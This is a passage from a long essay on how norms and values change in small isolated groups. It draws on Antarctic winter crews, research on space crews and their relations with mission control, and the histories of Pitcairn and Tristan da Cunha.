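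The third quarter of an Antarctic winter-over begins around the darkest time of the year, so it is hard to separate the effect of counting the days from that of darkness. High altitude also disturbs sleep, and cold affects the thyroid gland, which may affect mood. Still, the physical environment is probably not the main cause. Winterers say that isolation and confinement are harder to bear than the cold and the dark, and those at the harsher stations reported fewer symptoms other than poor sleep. If the third-quarter phenomenon exists, it should affect only groups that know when they will leave, not settlers who expect to stay for good.

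### Rules that hold for one winter

Palinkas calls the stations "microcultures" because each crew develops its own rules and customs. People arrive with different backgrounds, attitudes and values. Admiral Richard Byrd, who led an expedition in the late 1920s, noticed "a subtle reorganization of values" as the winter went on, and saw men who were normally ignored come into their own.

Many of the rules are practical. Crews ban dirty dishes in the mess hall, and they ban outdoor boots in shared rooms to keep out mud. Officers and scientists earn more than the other staff, but there is hardly anything to spend money on and everyone does some of the same chores, so status differences are less visible. These changes are mostly adaptations to station life rather than drift.

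Other customs seem closer to chance. One man at McMurdo worked nights and ate and slept at his workplace, so hardly anyone saw him all winter. A colleague had the idea of selling T-shirts with the words "I saw Chris". At the South Pole, people can join the Three Hundred Club by sitting in a sauna at 200°F and then running outside at −100°F in nothing but their boots. (A winter in Antarctica may even affect people's accents, as a later section describes.)

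Crews also enforce their norms. When some members of McMurdo's search-and-rescue team went up Mount Erebus without telling anyone and bad weather delayed their return, the rest of the station shunned them for putting others at risk.

Crews can also relax their norms when a colleague is in trouble. They generally accepted temporary relationships between men and women, but not if one of them was married. A mechanic whom Palinkas calls John received a letter that led him to suspect his wife of having an affair. He became depressed and his work suffered, until he began a relationship with a woman in the crew. Many disapproved, but they tolerated it because he needed the support and was doing his job properly again.

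Some stations keep part of their culture even though their crews change every year. Palinkas mentions plaques and memorials that remind each new crew of earlier expeditions. In the replacement experiments, by contrast, norms that suited nobody soon faded, so the customs that persist at stations may be the useful or enjoyable ones.

### Did their values change?

To find out whether a crew's values have changed, researchers need to question the same people about their values before and after the winter, because loneliness, cliques and a ban on boots aren't enough to show it. The usual tool is a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. It describes imaginary people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale.

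Of the ten values, the three most relevant here are power (status and control over others), benevolence (concern for the people one deals with regularly), and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

In *A systematic review of personal values research* (2019), Smith, Sandal and colleagues found 16 relevant articles on isolated and extreme settings. They reported that values, unlike personality, changed both during missions and between the start and the end. The studies below are typical in size, and only the first took place in a polar region. The table shows what happened to the three values.

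| Crew | Time away | Power | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Danish soldiers in Greenland | up to 26 months | rose | no clear change | fell, just short of significance |
| 12 space station crew members | 4 to 6 months | rose, then returned | fell, then returned | no lasting change |
| 6 men in a simulated Mars mission | 105 days | no clear change | fell | fell |
| 4 people in a Chinese confinement experiment | 180 days | fell | rose | fell |

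The Greenland study is the closest to a winter-over. Corneliussen, Leon and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Traits, Personal Values, and Conflict Resolution*, studied soldiers at two remote stations with winter crews of either two men or five or six. They had email, occasional phone calls and a three-week summer holiday. Their average score for power rose by about 0.7 points, but power was still among their least important values. The order of the ten values hardly changed, and independence and enjoyment were near the top both times.

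The rise in power is unlikely to be due to chance, even after accounting for the ten values tested. But the study had no comparison group of soldiers who stayed in Denmark, and men in their twenties may change over two years anyway. Two of the ten soldiers had already spent a year in Greenland when they first answered. Some gave their final answers before they went home, so the study can't show whether the change would have lasted.

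The soldiers' moods were about as good in the dark months as in the light ones, so darkness alone probably doesn't explain the change in their values. Corneliussen and colleagues suggest that universalism fell because life at a small station narrowed the men's interest in the outside world. Universalism also fell in both confinement experiments. If the effect is real, the settlers might come to care less about the society they left. But the groups were very small, and the findings for power and benevolence differ in direction.

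Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011), in *Personal values and crew compatibility*, also tested whether values become more alike, using six men sealed in a set of chambers in Moscow for the simulated Mars mission Mars-105. They found no sign of the convergence they had expected from groupthink. If anything, the men thought they were becoming more different from each other. The men formed three pairs that cut across nationality, and in two of the pairs they had similar values. Random copying among six people would have removed half of their variety in about four rounds, so either values don't spread this way or a round takes much longer than a few weeks.

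Answers to the questionnaire also reflect people's current circumstances. Two of the men in Mars-105 disliked the food and lost a lot of weight, and crew members who had problems with the food came to rate pleasure as more important. Hunger probably didn't change their lasting values, so measurements taken during a mission are weaker evidence about values than measurements taken some time after it.

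*Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* (Ma, Sandal and colleagues, 2019), which covers the Chinese experiment, also suggests that people adjust their values to live in a small group.

### Coming back

Palinkas reports that winter crews almost universally resent the replacements who arrive at the end of the winter and disrupt or criticise their routines. He thinks the crews may also be taking out their anxiety about rejoining society on the newcomers. A crew can therefore develop habits in about nine months that it will defend against people from its own country.

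Le Roy and colleagues tested their 17 winterers again two days after the crew returned. The winterers still showed signs of strain, though their scores didn't reach the level of a psychological disorder. The researchers recommend preparing crews for the return as well as for the winter. Two days is too soon to tell how long the difficulties last or which of them come only from tiredness after the journey.

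People who come home after years of working or studying abroad often have a similar experience, called reverse culture shock. They expect home to be familiar, but their friends have moved on and their own habits no longer fit. The twelve settlers would probably find this harder than a winter crew, because the outside society would have had more time to change. A winterer who returns after a year has missed some news and perhaps a few new words.

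The best evidence that values recover comes from space crews. Sandal and Smith (2024), in *Personal Values Among Crew Members During Long-Duration Space Missions*, asked twelve people about their values before, during and after four to six months on the International Space Station. During the missions, benevolence declined and power became more important, but the crew's values afterward were similar to those before. With only twelve people, the study could have missed a small lasting change. If the same is true of winter crews, much of the apparent change in values on the ice is a temporary adjustment to living there.

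If immigrants' opinions take more than a decade to shift noticeably, a single winter among a dozen colleagues, mostly from the same one or two countries, is unlikely to change an adult's values much.

Local norms probably disappear even faster than they form, since nobody at home enforces them. John, a crew member, had a relationship that the others tolerated as a way of getting through the winter. He ended it as the winter drew to a close and eagerly prepared to rejoin his wife and children.

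Some changes may last, and they are not necessarily bad. A study found that men who wintered at two New Zealand stations were more self-reliant and practical afterwards. Palinkas also compared 328 enlisted US Navy men who wintered at small stations with 2,396 others who had volunteered and passed the same screening, but whom the Navy sent elsewhere because there weren't enough places. Over an average of about five years, the winterers had 20% fewer first hospital admissions. He suggests that they had learned to cope with stress.

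However, the gap was largest for tumours, with 73% fewer admissions, and learning to cope with stress seems unlikely to have had such a large effect on cancer. The Navy may have chosen men who were healthier to begin with. Hospital records also don't show whether these men came home with different opinions.

Winterers are also unusual in that they choose to go, and psychiatrists screen out anyone who seems likely to struggle. Among the men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, those whose symptoms eased over the winter had less need to include others or to be included. People with less of this need may be slower than most to adopt a group's habits and quicker to drop them.

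They also know when they will leave and have families and jobs to go back to, which gives them a reason to treat a station's customs as temporary, as John did. The settlers in the example expect to live with their new rules permanently, and their children would grow up knowing no others. An Antarctic winter can show how quickly a group develops its own way of life, but it probably makes that way of life look easier to give up than it would be for settlers.

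## Space crews and mission control

Astronauts are as confined as an Antarctic winter crew, but in much closer contact with the people they work for. Controllers on the ground plan their days, monitor their equipment and hold planning meetings with them every morning and evening. If frequent contact is enough to keep a small team in agreement with the outside world, it should keep astronauts and controllers in agreement.

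Crew members may become irritated with their controllers, disagree with them about how to do the job, or change their values. These are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others. An astronaut can be furious with a controller whose plan is sensible, or cheerfully ignore an instruction that seems wrong, while both of them still care about the same things.

### The mutiny that didn't happen

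Gerald Carr, Edward Gibson and William Pogue were the last crew of Skylab, NASA's first space station. They spent 84 days there in the winter of 1973–74, longer than anyone before them had spent in space. According to the BBC's *Skylab*, NASA accepts that its planners did not give the crew the usual time to adjust, and the crew struggled to keep up with a very full schedule. AmericaSpace's *All the King's Horses* (2013) quotes Carr's description of the first five weeks as "nothing but a 33-day fire drill". On 28 December, about six weeks into the flight, he told the controller on duty that he would send a special message that evening. He wanted to discuss the crew's concerns the next day, even if it took a couple of hours and everything else had to wait.

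NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 “Strike” in Space* concludes from a review of the evidence that the astronauts and controllers settled the scheduling problems in a conference during the flight. IFLScience's *The bizarre story of the mutiny on board a space station* quotes an admission from the ground that Houston, used to shorter missions, had been working the crew too hard.

In Astronomy's *Was there really a “mutiny” aboard the Skylab space station?*, Gibson says the three Skylab astronauts had been taking turns to answer the radio. One day they miscommunicated, and nobody replied for a whole orbit of about 90 minutes. In the popular version, the crew went on strike, switched off the radio and took a day off. IFLScience traces that version to a 1976 book by Henry Cooper and a 1979 Harvard Business School study. Accounts disagree about whether the strike was on 27 or 28 December,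 and on the 28th Carr was sending in his status report and talking to the ground. NASA and Gibson both had reasons to play down a mutiny, but their account fits the dates better.

The dispute was about how much work three people could do in a day, and nobody seems to have questioned the purpose of the mission. The two sides were in contact throughout, but they mostly exchanged instructions and status reports, so the dispute took about six weeks to come to a head. Once Carr asked for a proper discussion, they resolved it quickly.

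### Taking it out on the ground

The psychiatrist Nick Kanas, who has spent decades studying how crews get on with their controllers, found that astronauts often show what psychologists call displacement. He told PsychiatryOnline that people under stress who can't talk about it may redirect their frustration toward people outside the group. Three astronauts who share a cabin for months have a strong reason not to quarrel with each other, and a controller they can't see is a safer target.

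Kanas and his colleagues tested this with weekly questionnaires about mood and the atmosphere in the group. Their first study, described in *Psychosocial issues in space*, covered 13 astronauts and cosmonauts on the Russian station Mir and 58 American and Russian controllers. A later study of the International Space Station brought the total to 30 crew members and 186 controllers, on missions lasting four to seven months, according to Kanas's summary in The Psychologist. Crew members who were tense or in a low mood tended to feel that mission control gave them little support. The link was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but significance doesn't measure how strong the link was. Researchers in Beijing found the same pattern in a simulated space station.

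A correlation between two questionnaire scores can't distinguish between displacement and other possible explanations. Controllers who really are unsupportive could put a crew in a bad mood, and the Skylab crew's complaints turned out to be justified. People in a low mood may also rate everybody as less supportive, including their friends.

Mood and group atmosphere did not change significantly during the missions, so there is little sign that the crews became steadily more estranged. Kanas suggested this was partly because the ground staff took such good care of them. If somebody was homesick, controllers arranged a call with their family or put a surprise package on the next shuttle. *Social and cultural issues during Shuttle/Mir space missions* reports that the controllers' mood was lower than the crews', although both groups did better than other work groups on Earth.

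Sandal's *Crew Tension during a Space Station Simulation* (2001) followed three people who spent 135 days in a copy of Mir in Moscow without such regular deliveries, and found more change over time. They competed for leadership at first, and in the middle of the stay they became less united and directed aggression at mission control. In the last weeks they quarrelled openly with each other, and one of them was excluded. Mission control may have served as a common enemy for a while, but a single group of three can't show whether that is typical.

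### Letting the crew run its own day

Letting crews plan more of their own work might reduce any irritation with controllers. *High Versus Low Crewmember Autonomy in Space Simulation Environments* (Kanas et al., 2013) studied crews on undersea missions, at an Arctic research site, and in the Moscow simulation Mars-105. It compared periods when controllers set the schedule with periods when crews planned much of it themselves. Crews with more control were generally in a better mood and more creative, and they still met their mission goals, but controllers became confused about their own role.

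In the Mars-105 simulation, the six men in the chambers and the 18 people monitoring them answered weekly questionnaires (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2011, *High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission*). For the first ten weeks, the controllers set the schedule and could talk to the crew in real time. For the last five, the crew planned their own work and every message took 20 minutes to arrive. Within those five weeks, the crew's mood improved, while the controllers became more anxious.

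Responses also differed within the crew. The four Russians rated their own performance higher under the new arrangement and the two Europeans rated theirs lower, so the crew's average rating stayed about the same. Low mood increased more among the Europeans than among the Russians.

When Sandal and colleagues interviewed the crew afterwards, most welcomed the change, and some called the reduced contact a relief. One minor reason was that the phone had kept waking men who slept badly at night and napped in the afternoon. The crew also resented decisions that came without reasons. One man pointed out that the crew included a doctor, an army captain and an airline captain, who could do a lot as long as they knew why, and added, "We do not just do things." Two were frustrated by how the controllers had responded when the crew asked for a different diet for colleagues who were losing weight.

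The men also differed over how to treat instructions. One said that the Russians worked out their own way of doing a task, whereas the Europeans blindly followed instructions from the ground. Another thought the difference was professional, because cosmonauts learn that nobody will blame them for a failure if they followed the written procedure. These explanations conflict, but either way the men probably brought the habits with them.

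The autonomous period came last and included the communication delay, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the crew making its own decisions from the effects of getting fewer calls or knowing that they would soon be out. Sandal and colleagues recommend introducing autonomy earlier in future simulations. HI-SEAS's *Mission operational autonomy* describes crews living in a simulated planetary base in Hawaii with near-full autonomy and a 20-minute communication delay. According to the paper, real missions will probably fall somewhere between that and the International Space Station, where controllers direct the work in real time. Handing over control gradually may matter as much as how much control the crew ends up with.

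### Fewer calls and fewer problems reported

Vadim Gushin and his colleagues at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow study what crews tell mission control, which reveals more about working relations than mood scores do. In Mars-500, the longest of the Moscow simulations, three Russians, two Europeans and a Chinese volunteer spent 520 days in sealed chambers, starting in June 2010. According to *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*, they could communicate only by email or video message, with a delay of up to 20 minutes depending on their simulated distance from Earth.

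The men told mission control less and less about their needs and problems and made more decisions themselves, based on their own knowledge and goals. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues report in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (2021) that this sometimes kept mission control from making good decisions, because the controllers no longer knew enough about the situation on board. Psychologists call this withdrawal from the ground "detachment".

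Supolkina and colleagues looked for the same thing in SIRIUS, a series of simulated Moon missions in the same chambers. The main mission, SIRIUS-19, lasted 120 days and had a crew of three women and three men. The crew could phone mission control without delay in the first and last ten days. In between, every message took five minutes each way.

| SIRIUS-19 | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
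| Phone calls between crew and ground | 320 | 34 |
| Total time on the phone | 11 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Average length of a call | about 2 minutes | about 2 minutes |

By the end, the crew and mission control used the phone about a tenth as often as at the beginning, though it worked just as well. The crew's video messages fell from about 200 in the first week to 115 to 120 a week towards the end, and the later ones mentioned problems and requests less often. The crew received 1,035 text messages from the ground, mostly formal instructions, and sent 145.

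A crew may call less often because it needs less help. By the last ten days, the SIRIUS crew had been operating the equipment for more than three months, and simulated stations need less specialist maintenance than real ones. Supolkina and colleagues accept this explanation but think fatigue may also have played a part. The evidence for fatigue in Mars-500 is mixed. Several of the men reported low energy in the last quarter, but they generally slept more over time, and *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* found impaired performance on an alertness test in only one of them.

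Researchers also can't tell how many problems a crew had by counting the ones it reported. If reports fell from ten a week to five, the crew might have had half as many problems, or just as many and kept half of them to themselves. To tell which, researchers would need an independent record of what went wrong in the chambers.

The withdrawal was at least partly reversible. The crews of both Mars-500 and SIRIUS-19 contacted the ground much more often during the simulated landing halfway through, then went quiet again. The SIRIUS-19 crew also became more alike in how much they said to the ground and how emotionally they spoke. They came to see their crewmates as more similar to themselves, whereas the men in Mars-105 thought they were growing further apart. The growing likeness in SIRIUS-19 could be drift, but six people learning the same job would also become more alike, and the two explanations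 can't be separated in this study.

### What a delay does

A radio signal reaches the Moon in a little over a second. It takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars when the planets are closest and about 22 minutes when they are furthest apart, so an answer takes between 6 and 44 minutes even if the other side replies at once.

When signals take 20 minutes each way, an instruction from the ground reaches a crew near Mars at least 40 minutes after the events it responds to. If the crew reports a strange noise from a pump at noon, the controllers hear about it at 12:20. They immediately ask whether the pump is hot, but their question arrives at 12:40, by which time somebody has probably switched the pump off and opened it. A ten-hour working day allows only 15 questions and answers in a row, fewer than the laboratory groups needed to agree on a name for a stranger's face.

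Delays also reduce shared context. On the phone, people can leave things out because the listener will interrupt if something is unclear. A delayed message has to include everything the other side might need, and the sender has to guess what that is. The pitch of the SIRIUS-19 crew's voices rose around days 8 to 12, when the delay began, which suggests that they found the change stressful at first.

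Supolkina and colleagues describe how communication delays can undermine trust, based mainly on Mars-500 and especially on a period of simulated complete loss of communication. A crew member who can't get prompt confirmation acts on a guess about what the controllers would want, and the controllers have to guess what the crew are doing. Each side then makes decisions based on an outdated idea of the other, becomes more dissatisfied with the contact, and shares less. This mechanism is plausible, but Mars-500 had no comparison crew without a delay, so the same thing might have happened anyway over 520 days.

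The relief in Mars-105 can still fit this account, because a delay stops both the phone calls that annoy people and the quick questions that would reveal a misunderstanding. A crew might therefore become less irritated with its controllers while its view of the task diverges further from theirs. Kanas's questionnaires would measure the first change but probably not the second.

### Whose values changed?

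The studies of values cover only the crews. Sandal and her colleagues used the Schwartz questionnaire in Mars-105 and Mars-500 and on the International Space Station. Sandal and Bye (2015) report in *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* that the men in Mars-500 came to put less emphasis on tradition, benevolence and stimulation, and more on self-direction, meaning independent thought and action. The men also came to blame more of the tension among themselves on differences in benevolence.

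Sandal, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, found that self-direction rose in both Moscow simulations but not on the space station, where crews stayed in real-time contact with the ground. The rise would fit crews learning to do without their controllers, but the earlier paper on Mars-105 had shown self-direction tending to fall. Benevolence fell in all three settings, though not in the Chinese confinement experiment.

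Judging by the fitted curves in Sandal and Smith's (2026) *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, astronauts' benevolence scores fell by roughly a third of a point on the six-point scale, and their power scores rose by somewhat more than half a point. Benevolence recovered, but power was still higher 7 to 10 days after landing than before the flight.

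Benevolence was lowest around the middle of the mission, when three of the six crew members usually went home and three others replaced them, often with a change of commander. Sandal and Smith suggest that the astronauts may have been competing for position in what was effectively a new group. If so, the dip in benevolence had little to do with isolation from Earth.

The fall in benevolence is also weak evidence about relations with the ground, because benevolence covers only the people one deals with regularly. Universalism, which covers everybody else, was the astronauts' highest-ranked value before and after the mission and didn't change significantly. Controllers didn't take the questionnaire in any of these studies, so the results can't show whether a crew's values moved away from theirs. Controllers have filled out weekly mood questionnaires for years, so asking them about their values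 once a month would be easy enough.

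## Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha

Astronauts and winter crews go home, so nobody can observe how their habits would have changed over fifty years. Small groups settled permanently on Pitcairn, in the South Pacific, and Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, and both islands are still inhabited two centuries later.

Nine mutineers from the British naval ship *Bounty* settled Pitcairn in January 1790 with six Polynesian men, eleven women and a baby. The *Bounty*'s mission was to collect breadfruit, which planters wanted to feed to the enslaved people on their sugar plantations, according to *A South Seas State of Nature* (2011). Tristan's community dates from November 1817, when a British garrison withdrew and left behind William Glass, a Scottish corporal, with his wife, their two children and two Englishmen.

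| | Pitcairn | Tristan da Cunha |
|---|---|---|
| At founding | 27 (1790) | 6 (1817) |
| Before many people left | about 190 (1856) | about 100 (1856) |
| Afterwards | about 45 (1864) | about 30 (1857) |
| 1930s | more than 200 | 167 (1936) |
| 2020s | 35 (2023) | 221 (2026) |

As far as anyone knows, nobody visited the Pitcairn settlers until the American ship *Topaz* called in 1808, eighteen years after they landed. Tristan had more contact at the start. The Reverend William Taylor wrote in *The Utmost Parts of the Earth* (1856) that at most two or three ships a year stopped there in the first four years, and in one of those years none did.

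Tristan later became more isolated. Rousset's history thesis, *Island Bodies* (2017), shows that whalers and ships bound for the Cape and the Indian Ocean called regularly in the mid-nineteenth century. Then steamships replaced sailing ships and most traffic took other routes. No ship called between 1909 and 1919. In *Tristan Da Cunha*, Macklin, the doctor on an expedition ship, describes how the people ran from their houses, "evidently very excited", when the ship blew its whistle off the island one morning in May 1922.

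### Pitcairn's first century

Each mutineer took one of the women as a partner, which left two women for the six Polynesian men. The settlers also learned to distil spirits. Within about four years, quarrels had turned violent, and by 1800 all the Polynesian men and all but one of the mutineers were dead, most of them killed by other settlers.

The survivor was John Adams. Another mutineer, Edward Young, had taught him to read from the ship's Bible, and Adams used it to bring up the children. When the *Topaz* arrived, the crew found one man, nine women and a crowd of pious young people who spoke English. In the copying model, a group that copies only one person loses all its variety in a single round, and in religion Pitcairn came close to that. The children had about nine women to learn cooking and other household skills from, and there the Polynesian influence lasted. (The islanders' mixed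 language belongs to a later section.)

It was largely luck that Adams, rather than one of the other eight mutineers, lived long enough to teach the children. A different survivor might have taught them something else, or nothing in particular. Chance caused this divergence, but it isn't drift, because the children had only one model and so didn't pick one at random.

Adams died in 1829. Two years later the islanders moved to Tahiti, but they soon came back. In 1832 an American adventurer called Joshua Hill arrived, and the islanders elected him president. His rule grew harsher and he imprisoned many of them, until they threw him out in 1838. In November of that year the captain of a visiting British warship helped them draw up a short code of laws. It made schooling compulsory and had the islanders elect a magistrate every year, with votes for women as well as men.

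By 1856 Pitcairn was overcrowded, and the whole population moved to Norfolk Island, a former prison colony that the British government had offered them. A few families, about 17 people in all, came back within three years, and others followed in 1864. If one islander in ten had a particular habit, there was about a 17% chance that nobody in a random group of 17 would have it, and the chance would have been higher for a group made up of families. The people who returned were also presumably those most attached to the old way of life, since they chose to go back.

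Their most sudden change was religious. In 1876 Seventh-day Adventists in the United States sent the islanders a box of tracts. Adventists are Protestants who keep Saturday as the Sabbath and expect Christ to return soon. The tracts had little visible effect for ten years. In 1886 a lay missionary called John Tay arrived, stayed for about five weeks, and persuaded almost everyone to worship on Saturday instead of Sunday. A mission ship came in 1890 to baptise them, and for a long time after that nearly every islander was an Adventist.

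Tay seems to have won the islanders over in five weeks, which the tracts had not done in ten years. This is what we would expect if a visitor has more influence than a letter. But some islanders may already have been half persuaded, and we can't tell from one case how much each factor mattered. The new religion lasted much longer than Tay's visit. If people in a group tend to follow the majority, a new belief can persist without further visits once most of them have adopted it.

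### The trials

The NZ Herald reported that in October 2004 a court convicted six Pitcairn men, including a former mayor, of sexual offences spanning 30 years. Four received prison sentences of two to six years for rape, and the other two received community service for indecent assault. The police investigation had begun after a British officer working temporarily on the island received a complaint in 1999.

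The men appealed on the ground that English law did not apply to them. Their lawyers wanted to argue that the *Bounty* mutineers and their descendants had always lived outside the law, but the judges would not hear the historical argument, and the hearing lasted two days instead of the expected two weeks (NZ Herald). The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British overseas territories, dismissed the appeal in October 2006.

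In the Privy Council's *Christian and Ors v The Queen* (2006), Lord Hoffmann explained that the British government had treated Pitcairn as its territory in a series of official acts since 1898, which the judges regarded as conclusive. A 1970 ordinance had brought English statutes of general application, including the Sexual Offences Act 1956, into force on the island as far as local circumstances allowed. The judges could think of no local circumstance that would make a law against rape unsuitable.

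The men also argued that the prosecution was unfair because nobody had published the Act on Pitcairn and the thin policing gave the impression that nobody would enforce it. The Privy Council accepted that it may be wrong to prosecute people under a law they could not reasonably have known about. But RNZ's *Pitcairn supreme court says English law applies in sex abuse cases* (2005) reported that the island's Supreme Court, sitting in Auckland, had ruled against the men on this point the year before, finding that the islanders had known at all relevant times that rape and other sexual offences were crimes.

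The ruling did not satisfy some lawyers. *The "Re-Colonising" of Pitcairn*, a law-review article, questions whether the islanders were British subjects and describes Britain's interest in the island as sudden and recent. The judges declined to go into the history, so their ruling does not show whether the islanders thought of themselves as British.

The findings of fact count against the idea that Pitcairn had forgotten the outside world's rule or had never learned it. But for three decades nobody on the island effectively enforced the rule against these men. Fewer than 50 people lived there at the time of the trials, so reporting an offence would usually have meant accusing a neighbour or a relative. The lower court rejected any suggestion that Pitcairn was a lawless society, and the crimes of six men do not show what everybody else valued. Still, people in a small group can know that outsiders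 forbid something long after it has become unsafe for them to object to it.

### Tristan's agreement

Before the garrison left Tristan, one of its officers drew up an agreement for Glass and his two partners to sign. Taylor, who lived on the island as a missionary in the 1850s, described a partnership in which Glass was to be the principal, but added that in practice all three were equal. The Norwegian-born sociologist Peter Munch, who first visited in 1937–38, argued in *Culture and Superculture in a Displaced Community* (1964) that the founders had set out three utopian ideals of their time: absolute equality, no government, and common ownership of property. Common ownership lapsed, but he argued that the other two lasted throughout the island's history.

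According to Taylor, Glass stayed because somebody had persuaded him that he could make a lot of money from seal skins and sea elephant oil. Equal shares are also an ordinary way to set up a small business, so it seems doubtful that the three men meant to found a utopia.

The membership of the Tristan group changed almost completely within a few years. One partner, Samuel Burnell, took a cargo to the Cape, spent the proceeds on drink and never came back. The other, John Nankivel, left in about 1822 because he didn't get on with some of the newcomers. Sailors and castaways replaced them. Glass, whom outsiders called the Governor, died in 1853. His widow and children moved to Connecticut, and by the end of 1857 about 70 of the island's 100 people had emigrated.

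Eighty years later Munch found a community in which nobody gave orders. Munch and Marske (1981), in *Atomism and Social Integration*, call it atomistic, meaning that people recognised no duty to the group as a whole. Each household ran its own affairs, and people admired those who minded their own business. Still, they did most large jobs together. According to Peaceful Societies (2006), several people might own a boat or some cattle together, others would help to build a house, and anyone with a good catch of fish gave some away. People chose their own partners for each task, so two people who fell out would usually have a friend in common with a reason to keep the peace.

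Tristan's norm of not interfering still needed some enforcement. The anthropologist J. B. Loudon studied how islanders used teasing in bringing up children. The website Peaceful Societies, which lists Loudon and Munch among its sources, reports that adults also relied on teasing, ridicule and gossip. Anyone who lost his temper in a quarrel was disgraced for life, while a person who ended a tense moment with a joke won respect. One islander said that "the worst thing you can do on Tristan is to be unkind".

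The equality seems to have been mainly between the men who headed households. Wives deferred to their husbands when male visitors were present, and parents punished disobedient children severely.

In the replacement experiments, norms that suited nobody faded within a few changes of membership, but Tristan's norm of equality outlasted its founders, their families and most of their neighbours. Newcomers may have learned it from the people already there, or conditions on the island may have kept producing it. Nobody on Tristan had soldiers or wages to make others obey, and launching a longboat through the surf takes a whole crew, so the islanders had reason to stay on good terms. If these conditions were responsible, a group with no written agreement might have ended up living in much the same way.

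Chance had a clearer role in a smaller rule, which kept islanders off the mountain on Sundays. In about 1823 a youth called Thomas Brown insisted on hunting goats there on a Sunday, against the wishes of Glass and others, and fell over a precipice in poor visibility. The islanders put up a board over his grave describing how he had died. The accident turned the existing disapproval of Sunday hunting into a ban, and according to Taylor, they never again let anyone belonging to the island go up the mountain on a Sunday.

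Equality also seems to have helped the Tristan islanders resist a domineering outsider. When a minister tried to run their lives in the 1930s, they answered "yes, Father", did just enough to placate him, and ignored the rest. Pitcairn, by contrast, made Joshua Hill its president. Perhaps the Tristan islanders' norms protected them better, or perhaps they found it easier to be patient because they expected a new minister in a few years.

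### Two years in England

In 1961 Tristan da Cunha's volcano erupted, and the British government evacuated everybody to England. The following year it decided they should stay there permanently. The islanders had no leaders who could speak for them, so they appointed some and sent petitions. When these went unanswered, they held a meeting, and in December 1962 they voted by 148 to 5 to go home. The Colonial Office gave in once it realised they would return on their own if they had to, and most of them went back in 1963.

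Munch describes this as the first time the islanders had united, and he takes their determination as a sign of how deeply they held their values. They had in fact met in 1907 to refuse another British offer to move them, so collective decisions were rare but not new. In 1904 the families had decided separately. According to a 1961 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, a naval ship offered to take everyone to the Cape, and three of the eleven families accepted. Each departure of this kind left a group more attached to the island.

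Two years of close contact with England therefore did little to change what these adults wanted, which fits the evidence that immigrants' opinions take a decade or more to shift. It also mattered that most of the islanders lived in one street near Southampton, so most of the people they saw every day were still from Tristan. According to Peaceful Societies, their children were shy and silent in English schools and much less aggressive than their classmates.

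Slower contact on Tristan itself has probably changed the islanders more. When a fishing company set up a factory around 1950 and paid wages, they disliked the effect of money on their relationships and sold each other very little, but they have since got used to it. They had almost no experience of competition in 1961, but by 2012 they were keen on competitive sport. They once refused alcohol even when visitors offered it, because they did not want to lose control of themselves, but in 2015 the island advertised for an alcohol counsellor. Their earlier abstinence may have begun because spirits were scarce, since in the 1820s they saw them only when a ship had some to spare.

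### Causes and speeds

| Change | Main cause | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Pitcairn: most of the men die in feuds | Setting (too few women, home-made spirits) | 4 to 10 years |
| Pitcairn: life ordered by the Bible | One person, who survived partly by chance | Less than 20 years |
| Pitcairn: rule by Hill | One person from outside | Removed after 6 years |
| Pitcairn: laws of 1838 | Outside contact, after Hill's rule | Months |
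| Pitcairn: Adventism | Outside contact, mainly one visitor | Weeks, or 10 years from the first tracts |
| Tristan: equality without government | Founders' agreement, setting | Immediate, and lasted over 140 years |
| Tristan: no hunting on Sundays | Chance accident | Immediate |
| Tristan: money in daily life | Outside contact | Decades |
| Tristan: competitive sport | Outside contact | At most 50 years |

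The classification is rough, because outside contact usually came through one person, such as Tay. None of these changes looks like drift in the strict sense. If random copying changed anything on the islands, it was probably nicknames, recipes and turns of phrase, which few visitors wrote down.

On these islands, values did not always change more slowly than habits. Pitcairn changed its religion in five weeks, while Tristan kept the same way of treating neighbours for more than a century. Pitcairn's conversion may have been a smaller change than it appears, since the islanders were already devout Protestants who read the same Bible as Tay.

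### Visitors' accounts

Nearly all the early evidence comes from people with a stake in the story. Adams was the only man left to describe the killings on Pitcairn, and as a mutineer he could have been hanged. Taylor, who wrote for a missionary society, credited the early harmony on Tristan to the settlers' fear of God. He also observed that the fewer they were, the more happily they lived together, and their small number explains the harmony at least as well. Sources differ even on how many people lived on Tristan. Taylor's history puts four men and two women there at the beginning of 1824, but a report from a ship that called that March gives 22 men and three women, perhaps because it included runaway sailors.

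Rousset explains how Tristan got its reputation. Augustus Earle, a travelling artist, was marooned there for eight months in 1824, and his 1832 book, the first widely read account of the settlement, presented it as an English rural idyll. Later in the century, visitors increasingly described the same community as isolated and degenerating, which Rousset connects with arguments in Britain about race and class. A historian who compared descriptions from 1830 and 1900 might overestimate how much the islanders had changed, because much of the difference came from changes in the people describing them.

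Observers could misread behaviour in the twentieth century too. In the 1930s doctors attributed a series of fainting spells among Tristan women to "female hysteria". Peaceful Societies (2016) describes the work of the historian Lance van Sittert, who interprets the spells as a form of political expression.

People also know about these two islands because they are unusual. A mutiny made Pitcairn famous, and Tristan advertises itself as the remotest inhabited island in the world. Failed settlements are mostly forgotten. In 1811 an American, Jonathan Lambert, claimed Tristan as his own kingdom and announced it in the Cape newspapers, but when the British garrison landed five years later only one of his party was left. In 1821 a shipwreck stranded more than 40 people for over three months on neighbouring Inaccessible Island. The passengers and crew quarrelled constantly, and kept quarrelling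 after Glass rescued them. If they had never been rescued, they might have founded a very different society a day's sail from his.

Visitors would have had little to write about in a settlement whose people went on speaking, praying and trading much as they had at home. Pitcairn and Tristan can therefore show how quickly a small community may change, or how long it may keep a norm, but they probably make life in such places seem more eventful than it usually is.

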